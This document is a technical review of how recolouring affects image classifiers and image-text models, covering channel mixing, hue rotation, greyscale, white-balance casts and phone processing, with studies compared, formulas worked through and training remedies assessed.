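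The nine weights lie between 0 and 1 and are the same for every pixel in an image. The scale s and the bias b adjust contrast and brightness. Kantipudi and colleagues chose s and b by eye to make the images look natural. They used s = 2 and b = 0 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and s = 1 and b = 30 for two harder sets, Caltech256 and TinyImageNet.

For the brown pixel (120, 80, 40) with s = 1 and b = 30, weights of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 give a new red value of R' = (24 + 72 + 16)/3 + 30 = 67. Weights of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 give G' = 78, and weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 give B' = 65. The new pixel, (67, 78, 65), is a dull, slightly greenish grey.

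Greyish results are typical. The weights average 0.5, so if M = (R + G + B)/3 is the mean of the pixel's three values, the expected value of each new channel is

E[R'] = E[G'] = E[B'] = sM/2 + b

All three expected values are equal, so the average outcome is a neutral grey. With the CIFAR-10 settings, its value is M, so the image keeps its contrast on average. With s = 1 and b = 30, its value is M/2 + 30, which maps black to 30 and white to about 158, halving the contrast.

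Any single draw still adds a tint, because each output channel has its own weights. For a grey pixel of value v, the standard deviation of each new channel is sv/6. On CIFAR-10, a grey of 120 averages 120 in each new channel, but a single draw typically differs from that by about 40, higher in one channel and lower in another. The operation weakens the original colours, adds a random tint and, on the two harder datasets, lowers contrast. These changes together cause the loss of accuracy.

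### Results over thirty trials

Kantipudi and colleagues mixed the colour channels of the test images in two ways. In the fixed scheme, they drew nine weights and used them for every image. In the per-image scheme, they drew new weights for each image. They repeated each test 30 times.

DenseNet121 classified 92.72% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Under per-image mixing it averaged 56.46%, a drop of 36 points. VGG16 and ResNet56 lost only 18 and 14 points on the same dataset. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels, ResNet101 fell from 59.19% to 26.72%, though the halved contrast contributed to the drop. DenseNet121's result on TinyImageNet is unreliable because its reported average over the 30 trials (31.09%) is higher than its reported maximum (29.23%).

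Accuracy varies much more between trials under fixed mixing than under per-image mixing. DenseNet121's accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 37.77% to 77.95% under fixed mixing, but only from 55.68% to 56.99% under per-image mixing. A fixed trial applies one colour transformation to all 10,000 images, so accuracy is high if the nine weights happen to produce a faint tint and low if they produce a strong one. A per-image trial averages over 10,000 different transformations, so mild and severe ones balance out. Over many trials, both schemes should give the same mean. The fixed trials averaged 60.23%, nearly four points more than the per-image ones, but their standard deviation was 10.93 points across 30 trials, so chance could plausibly produce a gap of that size.

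A single fixed transformation is therefore a poor measure of a network's sensitivity to colour. DenseNet121 would appear to retain 84% of its clean accuracy with one draw and 41% with another. Each coloured version of ImageNet-CD is also a fixed transformation, which is a reason to look at all of them together.

The paper's main figure, an average accuracy reduction of 41%, is relative to the original accuracy. The average drop across all three datasets and nine trained networks is about 26 percentage points. Some wrong answers also had very high softmax scores. In one example, DenseNet121 gave a picture of a car a score of 100% for "automobile" before mixing and 99.6% for "truck" afterwards.

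Kantipudi and colleagues point out that mixing channels reduced accuracy more than a standard adversarial attack, which left DenseNet121 with 67.43% accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, the attack made much smaller changes to the images, so the two results are not directly comparable. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) applied the same formula to other models, both vision transformers and convolutional networks, but reports that it did not achieve a high success rate.

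### Swapping channels without greying them

Reordering the channels changes an image's hues but not its saturation. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, put the green values in the red channel, the blue values in the green channel and the red values in the blue channel. This turns the brown pixel into (80, 40, 120), a purple. Its largest and smallest channel values are still 120 and 40, so its HSV saturation and value are unchanged. The swap rotates every hue by 240°.

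Singh and colleagues compared this swap with a greyscale conversion on six datasets, training ResNet18 from scratch on each. On every dataset, the model did best on the original colours, worse on greyscale and worst on swapped channels. On STL-10, which has ten everyday classes, its accuracy was 70.30% with the original colours, 64.13% in greyscale and 52.47% with swapped channels. On Oxford-Flowers, where colour helps to distinguish 102 kinds of flower, the accuracies were 92.03%, 16.88% and 9.68%, in the same order.

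Wrong colours thus do more harm than missing colours, even when saturation stays the same. One explanation is that wrong colours lead the classifier to a wrong class, as the errors on ImageNet-CD suggest. Another, from Singh and colleagues, is that greyscale images differ less from the training images. On STL-10, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the channels' histograms was 0.06 for greyscale and 0.10 for swapped channels. Both explanations could be true, and these experiments cannot distinguish between them. Singh and colleagues also cite studies in which people named objects fastest in their normal colours, more slowly in greyscale and slowest in unnatural colours. Classifiers show the same order, but the differences are much smaller for people.

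### Training on mixed images

Kantipudi and colleagues then added mixed images to the training set, with new random weights for each. DenseNet121's accuracy on mixed CIFAR-10 images rose from 56.46% to 88.67%, while its clean accuracy fell from 92.72% to 90.61%. Accuracy also depended much less on which weights were drawn, as the standard deviation between trials under fixed mixing fell from 10.93 points to 0.35. On TinyImageNet, ResNet101's accuracy on mixed images rose from 26.72% to 51.84% with no loss of clean accuracy. VGG19 gained less on Caltech256, reaching 40.07% on mixed images compared with 52.57% on clean ones.

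The training and test images went through the same transformation, with weights from the same range. The gains therefore show that a network can learn to handle this kind of recolouring with little downside, but not that it would be better at handling a coloured overlay or a missing channel, which Kantipudi and colleagues did not test.

The same limit applies to the remedy of Bao and colleagues, who trained their vision transformer on random subsets of the colour channels. At each training step they randomly chose how many of the three channels to use, and then which ones. Accuracy with the blue channel alone rose from 21.18% to 67.59%, and accuracy on full-colour images rose slightly, from 71.49% to 73.01%. However, the network had also trained on blue-only images.

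Singh and colleagues found some evidence that such training helps mainly with the distortion it includes. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet18 to recognise 200 species of bird. With random changes of hue, saturation, contrast and brightness during this training, the network scored 34.09% on swapped channels and 38.85% on greyscale. In a second version, they added random channel swaps and finished with a round of training on the original colours. Accuracy rose to 69.93% on swapped channels but only to 45.41% on greyscale, and clean accuracy fell from 75.07% to 71.5%.

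## Rotating hue and removing saturation

The channel swap that Singh and colleagues tested rotates every hue by 240°. Hue rotation can use any angle, so an experimenter can start with a barely visible change and increase it all the way round the colour wheel. Removing saturation is also a useful test because it removes colours without replacing them with wrong ones.

ImageNet-CD has versions with hue or saturation set to zero, but none with rotated hue. De and Pedersen followed it with a study of different hue shifts, *Effect of hue shift towards robustness of convolutional neural networks* (2022). Hue rotation is also a natural test for colour-equivariant networks, which have hue shifts built into their structure. In *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (2026), the training digits have hues from 0° to 120° and the test digits have the remaining hues.

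### Two ways to rotate a hue

The simpler method converts each pixel to hue, saturation and value (HSV), adds an angle θ to the hue (subtracting 360° if the sum exceeds 360°) and converts the result back to RGB. The brown pixel (120, 80, 40) has a hue of 30°, so adding 120° gives a hue of 150°. Saturation and value stay the same, so the largest channel is still 120 and the smallest still 40. The new pixel is (40, 120, 80), a bluish green.

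The other method treats red, green and blue as the three dimensions of a cube. Black sits at one corner and white at the opposite one, and all the greys lie on the line between them. A pixel's distance from this line shows how colourful it is, and its direction from the line gives its hue. Turning the pixel about the line by an angle θ gives

R' = uR + vG + wB

G' = wR + uG + vB

B' = vR + wG + uB

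where

u = (1 + 2 cos θ)/3

v = (1 − cos θ)/3 − (sin θ)/√3

w = (1 − cos θ)/3 + (sin θ)/√3

The rows of the rotation matrix are therefore (u, v, w), (w, u, v) and (v, w, u). The three weights always add up to 1, so a grey pixel doesn't change. At θ = 120°, u and v are 0 and w is 1, so R' = B, G' = R and B' = G, and the brown pixel again becomes (40, 120, 80). At 240°, the formulas give the swap used by Singh and colleagues.

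The two methods always agree at 120° and 240°, where both reorder the channels, but generally differ at other angles. At 90°, the brown pixel becomes (40, 120, 40) with the HSV rotation and (57, 126, 57) with the cube rotation. The HSV rotation preserves the largest and smallest channel values, whereas the cube rotation preserves the average of the three channels, here 80.

The cube rotation can also produce values outside the valid range. Rotating pure red, (255, 0, 0), by 60° gives (170, 170, −85). Software has to clip the negative value to 0, which leaves a dark yellow and raises the channel average from 85 to 113. For the same rotation, the HSV method gives a bright yellow, (255, 255, 0), and it never needs clipping.

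Neither method preserves luma, which gives green the most weight. For example, a pure red flower and a leaf of (0, 130, 0) both have a luma of 76, so the flower would vanish against the leaf in a greyscale copy. After a rotation of 120°, the flower is pure green with a luma of 150, and the leaf is dark blue with a luma of 15. A hue rotation can therefore create or remove the light-dark contrast that people see. This matters most in comparisons with human vision, since a network receives the raw channels.

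A different formula changes saturation and leaves luma alone. If Y is the pixel's luma, each channel value x becomes

x' = Y + s(x − Y)

Setting s = 1 keeps the original colour, and s = 0 gives a greyscale picture, in which the brown pixel is (87, 87, 87). Setting s = −1 produces the opposite colour at the same luma, a greyish blue (55, 95, 135). Strong colours may again need clipping.

### Nine training recipes for one network

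Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *The Shape of Events*. They trained nine versions of ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, and tested each on ImageNet's validation images, both in greyscale and with the hue rotated in HSV in steps of 36°, from 0° to 324°.

With ordinary training, the network classifies 73.9% of the original images correctly. Its accuracy averages 61.8% over the ten hue angles, which include the unrotated images, and about 60.5% over the nine rotated sets alone, 13.4 points lower than on the originals. The network scores 62.45% in greyscale, so on ImageNet wrong colours reduce accuracy only slightly more on average than missing ones, although accuracy falls sharply at certain angles.

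Three of the other recipes change the training images. Adversarial training uses images altered to cause errors, with each channel value shifted by up to 8 levels out of 255. Noise training adds random noise to about half of the images. The third recipe mixes ordinary photographs with stylised copies, in which the textures of a painting replace the original ones.

The remaining five use a teacher, a second network whose class probabilities the student learns to match. One teacher saw ordinary photographs, one saw greyscale copies and one saw copies reduced to pure black and white. The last two students share a teacher trained on recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness at each pixel. These recordings, made by pointing the camera at ImageNet photographs on a monitor, contain edges but no colour. The student looks at the coloured photograph and has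 to reproduce the answer of a teacher that never saw the colours. Its training loss is

(1 − α) × (error on the correct label) + 9α × (mismatch with the teacher)

Kihara and colleagues set α to 0.2 for most students and to 1 for one that learned only from the event teacher. They later added a student whose teacher received only edge maps (white outlines on black).

The table gives accuracies in per cent. A separate test measures shape bias using images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape, out of those that follow either the shape or the texture.

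| Training recipe | Original images | Average over ten angles | Greyscale | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 61.8 | 62.45 | 0.212 |
| Adversarial | 66.0 | 50.6 | 49.50 | 0.572 |
| Noise | 74.4 | 62.6 | 63.32 | 0.258 |
| Stylised images | 72.2 | 62.3 | 62.53 | 0.428 |
| Colour teacher | 74.7 | – | 62.97 | 0.214 |
| Greyscale teacher | 74.6 | – | 69.51 | 0.251 |
| Black-and-white teacher | 64.8 | – | 56.20 | 0.284 |
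| Event teacher and labels | 69.7 | 65.4 | 64.64 | 0.375 |
| Event teacher alone | 53.5 | 52.4 | 52.58 | 0.487 |
| Edge-map teacher (added later) | 71.2 | 66.1 | 65.1 | 0.270 |

Kihara and colleagues plotted the hue results for the colour, greyscale and black-and-white teachers but did not report averages. They say the colour teacher's student was about as sensitive to hue as the ordinary network. The other two teachers' students were less sensitive than the ordinary network, but not less sensitive than the main event-taught student.

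The main event-taught student, whose teacher receives no colour information, scores 3.6 points higher than the ordinary network on the hue average but 4.2 points lower on the original images. The greyscale teacher's student avoids this loss and scores highest on greyscale images, but its training probably included greyscale copies, which would make that test easier.

The event-taught student's advantage also shrinks when both networks train for longer and with more augmentation. The ordinary network then averages 63.96% over the nine rotated sets and the student averages 65.76%, a gap of 1.8 points compared with about 4.5 under the original training recipe.

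### Does relying on shape protect against colour changes?

Networks with a stronger shape bias do not consistently cope better with recolouring, even though it leaves an object's outline intact. Adversarial training produces the strongest shape bias but by far the largest loss under hue rotation, with accuracy averaging 15.4 points lower than on the original images. Training on stylised images doubles the shape bias of the ordinary network, but improves its average accuracy under hue rotation by only half a point and its greyscale accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The student of the edge-map teacher has the highest hue average in the table, although its shape bias barely changes. People, who have a shape bias of 0.959 on the same test, do seem to fit the idea that relying on shape helps with recolouring.

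One reason is that the test sets shape against texture and gives little information about colour as a separate clue. A network can rely more on a fire engine's outline than on its surface texture and still rely on its red colour. Kihara and colleagues also cite work by Burgert and colleagues (2025) showing that a network that relies on shape in this test may not depend on it in ordinary pictures.

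The more stable networks all learned from a teacher that saw no colour. Matching such a teacher rewards a student for ignoring colour, whereas stylised images only discourage it from using texture. The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the idea, that relying on edges that remain visible without colour helps. A high shape-bias score does not guarantee that a network relies on such edges.

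It is less clear why adversarial training makes the network more sensitive to hue. Kihara and colleagues suggest that it suppresses fine texture, so the network relies more on colour. However, their adversarial recipe also left out RandAugment, which randomly alters images, including their colours, and ran for 50 passes through the data instead of 120. Either difference could have made the network more sensitive to hue. The student taught only by the event teacher also trained without RandAugment and loses only about one point, so leaving it out isn't always harmful. Kihara and colleagues trained all the students from the same random seed, so gaps of half a point between recipes could be chance.

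Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in an earlier and larger comparison, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They tested five versions of ResNet-50 with increasing amounts of adversarial training. Shape bias rose with each increase, but the networks became more vulnerable to random image degradations. Rotating an image by 90° cut their accuracy by 50%.

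### Greyscale, negatives and wrong colours across datasets

The drop in accuracy depends heavily on what the network has to recognise. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet18 on each of six datasets in the original colours, then tested it on images in greyscale and on images with hues rotated by 240°. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Classes | Original | Greyscale | Hues turned by 240° |
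|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 10 | 88.10 | 80.59 | 73.45 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 37 | 88.51 | 72.06 | 61.59 |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny images) | 100 | 61.39 | 34.13 | 31.53 |
| Oxford-Flowers | 102 | 97.37 | 64.77 | 56.27 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 200 | 77.39 | 30.99 | 17.62 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 47.52 | 24.38 | 21.96 |

The network keeps 91% of its accuracy on STL-10 in greyscale but only 40% on the birds, where plumage colour often distinguishes similar species. On the flowers, a network first trained on ImageNet is almost four times as accurate in greyscale as one trained from scratch, but only about five points more accurate on the original colours. Most of the benefit of this earlier training therefore appears only when the colours are missing or wrong.

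Singh and colleagues ask whether having more classes makes a network more dependent on colour. Results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, are evidence against this as a general rule, because the ordinary network of Kihara and colleagues keeps 85% of its accuracy there in greyscale. Image size may also matter, since the pictures in CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are so small that they contain little detail a network could use instead of colour. Singh and colleagues also propose looking at how typical an object's colour is. They cite Tanaka and Presnell, who found that colour helps people recognise natural objects such as fruit but makes little difference for man-made ones such as aeroplanes.

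A photographic negative is harsher than greyscale or a hue rotation. It replaces each value x with 255 − x, which turns the brown pixel into (135, 175, 215), a pale blue. The hue moves by 180°, from 30° to 210°, but light and dark also swap, and the pixel's luma rises from 87 to 168. A fall in accuracy on negatives would therefore combine the effects of wrong colours and reversed shading.

Singh and colleagues also applied their histogram comparison to negatives. The divergence from the original pictures across the six datasets was 0.27 to 0.34 for negatives, compared with 0.07 to 0.15 for the channel swap and 0.04 to 0.10 for greyscale. They used the swap in their accuracy tests because it changes the pictures less than negatives do, and reported no accuracy for negatives.

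The divergence is a limited measure of how strange a picture looks because it treats each channel separately. If a picture's three channels have similar histograms, swapping them gives a divergence near zero, even if the picture now shows a blue strawberry on purple leaves.

### Comparisons with people

In simple tests, removing colour reduces the accuracy of networks only slightly more than that of people. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) showed photographs to three observers for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a patch of noise that limited further visual processing. The observers then picked one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Their accuracy was 1.88% lower on greyscale photographs than on coloured ones, which was not a significant difference. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 lost 4.81% on average, a small but significant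 drop.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, added a test with false colours and six observers. They wanted each colour to look like the opposite of the original at the same luminance, so they measured the light from their monitor and calculated how strongly it would excite the three types of colour receptor in the eye. They then converted each picture to a colour space with one luminance channel and two colour channels, and reversed the sign of the latter two. This is a more careful version of setting s to −1 in the saturation formula. Only 0.34% of pixels needed clipping. People and networks again performed about equally well on the false-colour images, although people were better on the other distortions, including noise, blur and rotation of the whole picture.

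These results look far milder than the drop of more than 11 points that Kihara and colleagues measured in greyscale, at least partly because there were only 16 broad categories, so a network that mistook one breed of dog for another was still correct. The photographs also came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had probably learned from the same pictures in their original colours. The experiments show that people and networks can both recognise a dog in false colours, but do not test whether either can still identify the breed.

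People and networks differ much more clearly under a strong tint. In *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020), 63 people and three networks classified pictures overlaid with a primary colour. Median accuracy fell from 85.71% to 80.95% for the people and from 76.19% to 38.10% for the networks. The networks' drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.109), which the paper attributes to differences between them. The sample size is a simpler explanation, because a paired rank test on three networks, with the usual normal approximation, cannot give a p-value below 0.109 even if all three get worse. The size of the drop is consistent with the results on ImageNet-CV, but three networks are too few to estimate it precisely.

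Newer networks have caught up with people on distorted images in general. Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with 90 observers in 2021, and the best vision transformer, trained on 14 million images, exceeded human accuracy on average over 17 test sets. The sets include the twelve distortions from 2018, but most involve noise, blur, texture or shape, so the average is weak evidence about colour in particular.

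### Image-text models and unusual colours

Objects with unusual but real colours, such as a yellow aubergine, are a more natural test than rotated hues. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* aimed to provide such a test with its fruit and vegetable set, on which CLIP lost 30 points. The images were found by searching for every combination of the 37 class names and nine colours, so the searches must have included ordinary combinations, such as "yellow lemon", which probably made the set easier.

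The paper's remedy is to describe each class with visual attributes chosen from sample images. This raises CLIP's accuracy by 4.6 points on ordinary pictures and 3.8 points on the coloured set, so the better descriptions help CLIP in general but don't make it less sensitive to the change in colour.

A cleaner design would change only the object's colour. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) describes a set of images like this, built to compare people with image-text models. It contains outline drawings of 220 objects, each coloured once in a typical colour and once in an implausible one. OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested the typical colours, and the implausible ones came from an existing dataset. Since the outline is identical in both versions, a different answer can only be due to the colour.

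CLIP also has trouble matching colours to the parts of a picture. Arias and colleagues showed it images of a single shape on a plain background and asked for the shape's colour. CLIP was right 73% to 92% of the time in most conditions, but when the shape was black, grey or white on a coloured background, its accuracy fell to 0.19% and it named the background's colour instead. When a coloured shape was on a neutral background, CLIP identified the background's colour only 5% of the time. This could help explain why tints are so disruptive, because a strong colour anywhere in the picture can dominate CLIP's answer. However, the link is indirect because CLIP was asked to name colours, not objects.

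Colour can even change how a model interprets written words. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (Ide, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested four image-text models on pictures of short sentences that mixed positive and negative words. The models rated each sentence as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). Compared with plain black text, green or blue positive words raised the score of Qwen2-VL-7B, the most sensitive model, by as much as 0.42, and red negative words lowered it by as much as 0.48. One version of another model, LLaVA, shifted by at most 0.03. All four are small open models, well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, and judging sentences is a different task from recognising objects. Still, the large differences between the models suggest that this kind of colour bias depends on how developers build and train a model.

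## Colour casts produced by cameras and white balance

Cameras produce colour casts, usually because their software estimates the colour of the light incorrectly. These casts are mostly weaker than a green overlay or a missing channel, but they are far more common in real photographs.

### From sensor values to an RGB image

*Image Color Correction, Enhancement, and Editing* (Afifi, 2021) describes how a typical camera processes an image, although manufacturers vary the steps. The sensor's raw values are proportional to the light that reached each point. The camera subtracts the small signal the sensor produces in darkness, fills in the missing colour values, reduces noise and applies white balance. A 3 × 3 matrix then converts the sensor's red, green and blue values, which depend on its filters, to a standard colour space.

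The remaining steps make the picture attractive. Look-up tables change hues and saturation, another conversion compresses the colours into the range an ordinary image file can hold, and a tone curve sets brightness and contrast. These adjustments differ between camera models and between photo styles such as "landscape" and "portrait", so two cameras can produce visibly different colours for the same scene.

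In the simplest model of white balance, a pixel's raw value in each colour channel is the share of light that the surface reflects in that channel multiplied by the strength of the light in that channel. Under a warm bulb, a grey card might give raw values of 0.5 for red, 0.4 for green and 0.2 for blue. Multiplying them by gains of 0.8, 1 and 2 makes all three 0.4, so the card looks grey.

The camera has to estimate the white-balance gains because it records only the product of surface reflectance and light. A cream wall under white light and a white wall under a warm bulb can give the same raw values. One old method, grey world, assumes that the average colour of a scene is grey. In a close-up of a lawn, it would attribute the green of the grass to the light and shift the picture towards magenta. Photographers also cause errors, for instance by leaving the camera on its setting for indoor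 bulbs when they go outside. The camera then compensates for orange light that is absent, and the pictures come out blue.

### Why rescaling cannot repair the finished picture

In the raw data, a white-balance error is easy to fix by dividing out the wrong gains and applying the right ones. A simple brightness curve would not change that. If the curve raises each value x to a power p, then

(gx)^p = g^p x^p

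so a wrong gain g in the raw data becomes a wrong gain g^p in the finished picture, and rescaling can still remove it. The other steps cause the trouble. The colour matrix mixes the three channels, clipping discards everything above the maximum, and the look-up tables and tone curve treat light and dark colours differently.

Afifi gives an example from a photograph with a strong blue cast, in which a grey patch on a colour chart has the value (76, 115, 185). Multiplying red by 1.5132 and blue by 0.6216 restores the patch to (115, 115, 115), but it also turns a white part of a bridge into (255, 201, 158), a pale orange. Dividing 158 by 0.6216 shows that the bridge's blue value was about 254 before the correction. This was already at the top of the scale, so the cast had raised it less than in the grey patch, and the correction removes too much blue.

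Afifi also corrected 62,535 wrongly balanced pictures and measured the remaining error in ΔE 2000, a scale of visible colour difference. Rescaling the channels to make a known grey patch neutral left an average error of 4.69. Undoing the standard brightness curve first, a common recommendation, lowered it only to 4.59. Afifi's own method, which also uses products and squares of the channel values, left 3.58 without needing the location of the grey patch. On 2,881 pictures from other cameras, the three methods left errors of 8.53, 8.15 and 5.60, respectively.

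### Simulating white-balance errors

Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, simulated white balance errors because photographing the ImageNet classes again with the wrong settings would be an enormous task, and web images rarely come with raw files. They started from 1,797 correctly balanced photographs, each with ten other versions made from the same raw file. The versions combine two photo styles with five colour temperatures (2850, 3800, 5500, 6500 and 7500 K). Each temperature describes the colour of light for which the software compensates. A daylight scene turns blue at 2850 K, which compensates for an orange bulb, and orange at 7500 K, which compensates for bluish shade.

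For each pair of correct and altered pictures, Afifi and Brown fitted a matrix M with 3 rows and 9 columns that maps the correct colours to the altered ones as closely as possible:

(R', G', B') = M × (R, G, B, RG, RB, GB, R², G², B²)

On a scale from 0 to 1, the brown pixel (120, 80, 40) has nine inputs: its channel values (0.47, 0.31, 0.16), their pairwise products (0.15, 0.07, 0.05) and their squares (0.22, 0.10, 0.02). Each new channel is a weighted sum of all nine. The products and squares allow the cast to differ between light and dark colours, which a single gain per channel cannot do.

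To alter a new picture that has no raw file, the program summarises its colour histogram in 55 numbers and finds the 25 reference photographs with the most similar summaries. The subject plays no part in this search, so a beach could match a sandstone wall. The program then averages the 25 matrices for the chosen temperature and style. If d_j is the distance to reference photograph j, its weight is

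α_j = exp(−d_j²/2σ²) / Σ_k exp(−d_k²/2σ²)

with σ = 0.25, so the closest matches count most.

### A similar loss for six networks

Afifi and Brown excluded 899 greyscale pictures from the ImageNet validation set and made ten versions of each of the remaining 49,101 images, 491,010 in all. ImageNet-CD also has 49,101 originals, so the two test sets probably use the same photographs.

The simulated colour casts lowered top-1 accuracy by 11.2 points for AlexNet, 11.1 for ResNet-50, 10.9 for ResNet-101, 10.7 for GoogLeNet, 10.4 for VGG-16 and 10.2 for VGG-19. These losses differ by at most one point, whereas deleting the green channel in ImageNet-CD lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy by 17.3 points and AlexNet's by 52.5. The networks differ more in the share of accuracy they keep under the casts, which is about 80% for AlexNet and about 86% for ResNet-101, based on the clean accuracies that PyTorch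 publishes.

Each drop in accuracy is an average over mild and strong casts. Afifi and Brown note that one of the five colour temperatures usually looks close to correct, so about a fifth of the test images may have hardly any cast. If accuracy did not fall on those images, it must have fallen by about 13 to 14 points on average on the others, and presumably by more on those with the strongest casts.

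Averaging and mildness do not fully explain why the losses are so similar, because AlexNet lost far more than ResNet even on some of the milder versions in ImageNet-CD, such as the newspaper colours. AlexNet may be more robust to camera-like casts than to other recolouring, or the two studies may have used differently trained copies of it. All six networks date from 2012 to 2015, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

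### Which artificial distortions resemble a camera's cast

Multiplying each channel by its own factor is the closest simple imitation of a white-balance error. Black pixels stay black and light greys take on a tint, as they do when a camera makes this error. The imitation fails mainly for strong colours and for pixel values near the maximum, as in the bridge example.

A uniform overlay is less realistic, because it adds colour to black pixels and lowers contrast. Blue and orange overlays resemble the simulated casts more than green and magenta ones do, because the five colour temperatures run mainly from blue to orange. ImageNet's colours also vary more between red and blue than between green and magenta, which could help explain why the simulated casts reduce accuracy less than a green or magenta overlay does. Some fluorescent lamps, for instance, produce real green casts, but the simulation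 barely covers them.

Rotating the hues is a poor imitation of a real colour cast because it leaves greys unchanged, although a cast is easiest to see in greys. A large rotation can also turn grass purple. Removing saturation has no counterpart in white balance. Deleting a channel is like setting its gain to zero, which is far beyond any ordinary camera error. Random channel mixing has the same form as the camera's colour matrix, but manufacturers choose the weights in that matrix to give natural colours.

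### A check with raw files

The simulation could be too harsh or too mild, so Afifi and Brown also tested casts made directly from raw data. They collected 518 raw photographs of objects in the ten CIFAR-10 classes and processed them with Adobe Camera Raw, software that closely reproduces a camera's processing. They cropped the photographs to the objects and varied the colour temperature and style, which gave 15,098 test images.

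A version of AlexNet retrained for CIFAR-10 scored 79.2% on pictures with automatic white balance, from which Afifi and Brown had removed any with a visible cast, and 73.4% on pictures with the varied settings. SmallNet, a small network that they trained from scratch, fell from 46.7% to 40.4%. These realistic white-balance errors reduced accuracy by 5.8 and 6.3 points, less than half as much as simulated casts did on CIFAR-10's own test images, where AlexNet fell from 93.3% to 79.7% and SmallNet from 79.9% to 65.5%.

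The simulation may exaggerate the damage, in which case the ImageNet drops would be too high as well. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulation, because the raw photographs come from other collections and both networks classified them much less accurately even without a cast. The CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 pixels wide, which may make colour matter more.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. Under simulated casts, AlexNet lost 24.2 points on CIFAR-100, while two networks that label every pixel of a scene lost only about 2.5 points of pixel accuracy.

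### Correcting the pictures or training on the errors

Afifi and Brown tried three remedies. The first corrects the white balance of each test image before classification, using the correction method from Afifi's thesis. The second also corrects the training images, in case some have colour casts. The third leaves the test images uncorrected and adds simulated white-balance errors to the training set.

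Afifi and Brown compared these with two common kinds of colour jitter. RGB jitter adds a random amount to each channel, while HSV jitter shifts the hue and rescales saturation and value. Since no standard settings exist, they chose the ones that gave the best results. They did not correct the simulated test images, because the correction works in much the same way as the simulation and would have had an unfair advantage. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent under colour casts.

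| Remedy | SmallNet, simulated casts | SmallNet, casts from raw files | AlexNet, simulated casts | AlexNet, casts from raw files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 40.4 | 79.7 | 73.4 |
| Correct test images | – | 46.1 | – | 77.2 |
| Correct training and test images | – | 49.2 | – | 78.4 |
| Train with HSV jitter | 74.7 | 46.2 | 86.4 | 77.1 |
| Train with RGB jitter | 76.5 | 47.5 | 87.2 | 77.9 |
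| Train on simulated errors | 78.6 | 49.6 | 88.9 | 78.8 |

Training on simulated errors gives the best result in every column. It raises SmallNet's accuracy by 13.1 points under simulated casts and from 79.9% to 80.9% on the original CIFAR-10 images. AlexNet's accuracy on the original images falls from 93.3% to 92.6%. As Afifi and Brown acknowledge, the columns with simulated casts favour this remedy because the same program altered the training and test images. The columns with raw files are a fairer test.

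RGB jitter achieves about four-fifths of the same gain, including on the raw files. Afifi and Brown argue that ordinary jitter is unsuitable because it creates colours that real cameras do not, such as green skin. Their results suggest that realism helps, but that most of the benefit comes from varying the colours at all. The exact size of the advantage over jitter is uncertain because many of the 15,098 images show the same objects in different colours. They therefore provide much less independent evidence than 15,098 images of different objects would, and a gap of one point could be chance.

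Correcting the test images is useful when a network cannot be retrained, and it recovers 3.8 of the 5.8 points that AlexNet lost. A network already trained on simulated errors gains nothing from the correction. AlexNet trained this way scored 78.7% with it and 78.8% without it.

### Phones and their image processing

Differences between phones can reduce accuracy even when nobody has chosen a wrong setting. In *HeteroSwitch*, Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024) displayed ImageNet pictures from 12 classes on a monitor in a dark room and photographed them with nine phones from Samsung, LG and Google. They trained a network on the pictures from one phone and tested it on those from each of the others. Accuracy fell in every case, by 1.0% to 50.7%, with an average of 19.4%. These are probably relative losses, as most percentages in the paper are. The smallest loss was between two Google phones,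 and the largest was when a network trained on pictures from the Galaxy S9 was tested on pictures from the newer Galaxy S22.

The phones' processing reduces the differences between their sensors. When raw values replaced the finished pictures, the average loss rose to between 32% and 56%, depending on the phone. To find out which processing steps matter most, Kim and colleagues trained a network on pictures from a standard processing sequence, then left out one step at a time during testing. Leaving out white balance cut accuracy by 56.0%, and leaving out the tone curve cut it by 49.2%. The first figure is consistent with the smaller drops that Afifi and Brown measured, because omitting white balance is a more severe error than using the wrong preset.

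As a remedy, Kim and colleagues multiplied each channel of the training images by a random factor and applied a random brightness curve. The phones trained one shared network without exchanging pictures, a method called federated learning. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 63.8% on the worst phone and from 64.0% to 66.8% on average over all phones. The random factors are the simple imitation of white balance described above, and they helped with real phone pictures even though they do not imitate the later processing steps.

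Changing phones does not always reduce accuracy much. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) found that accuracy differed between two phones by at most 3.6 points in 11 of 13 classes of waste. For mango and potato peel the gap was between 9.7 and 27.6 points, which the paper attributes to difficult objects. But the hardest objects in those classes were all photographed with the same phone, so the data cannot fully separate the effect of the phone from that of the objects. The classifiers had probably also trained on pictures from both phones, which makes this an easier test than the one by Kim and colleagues.

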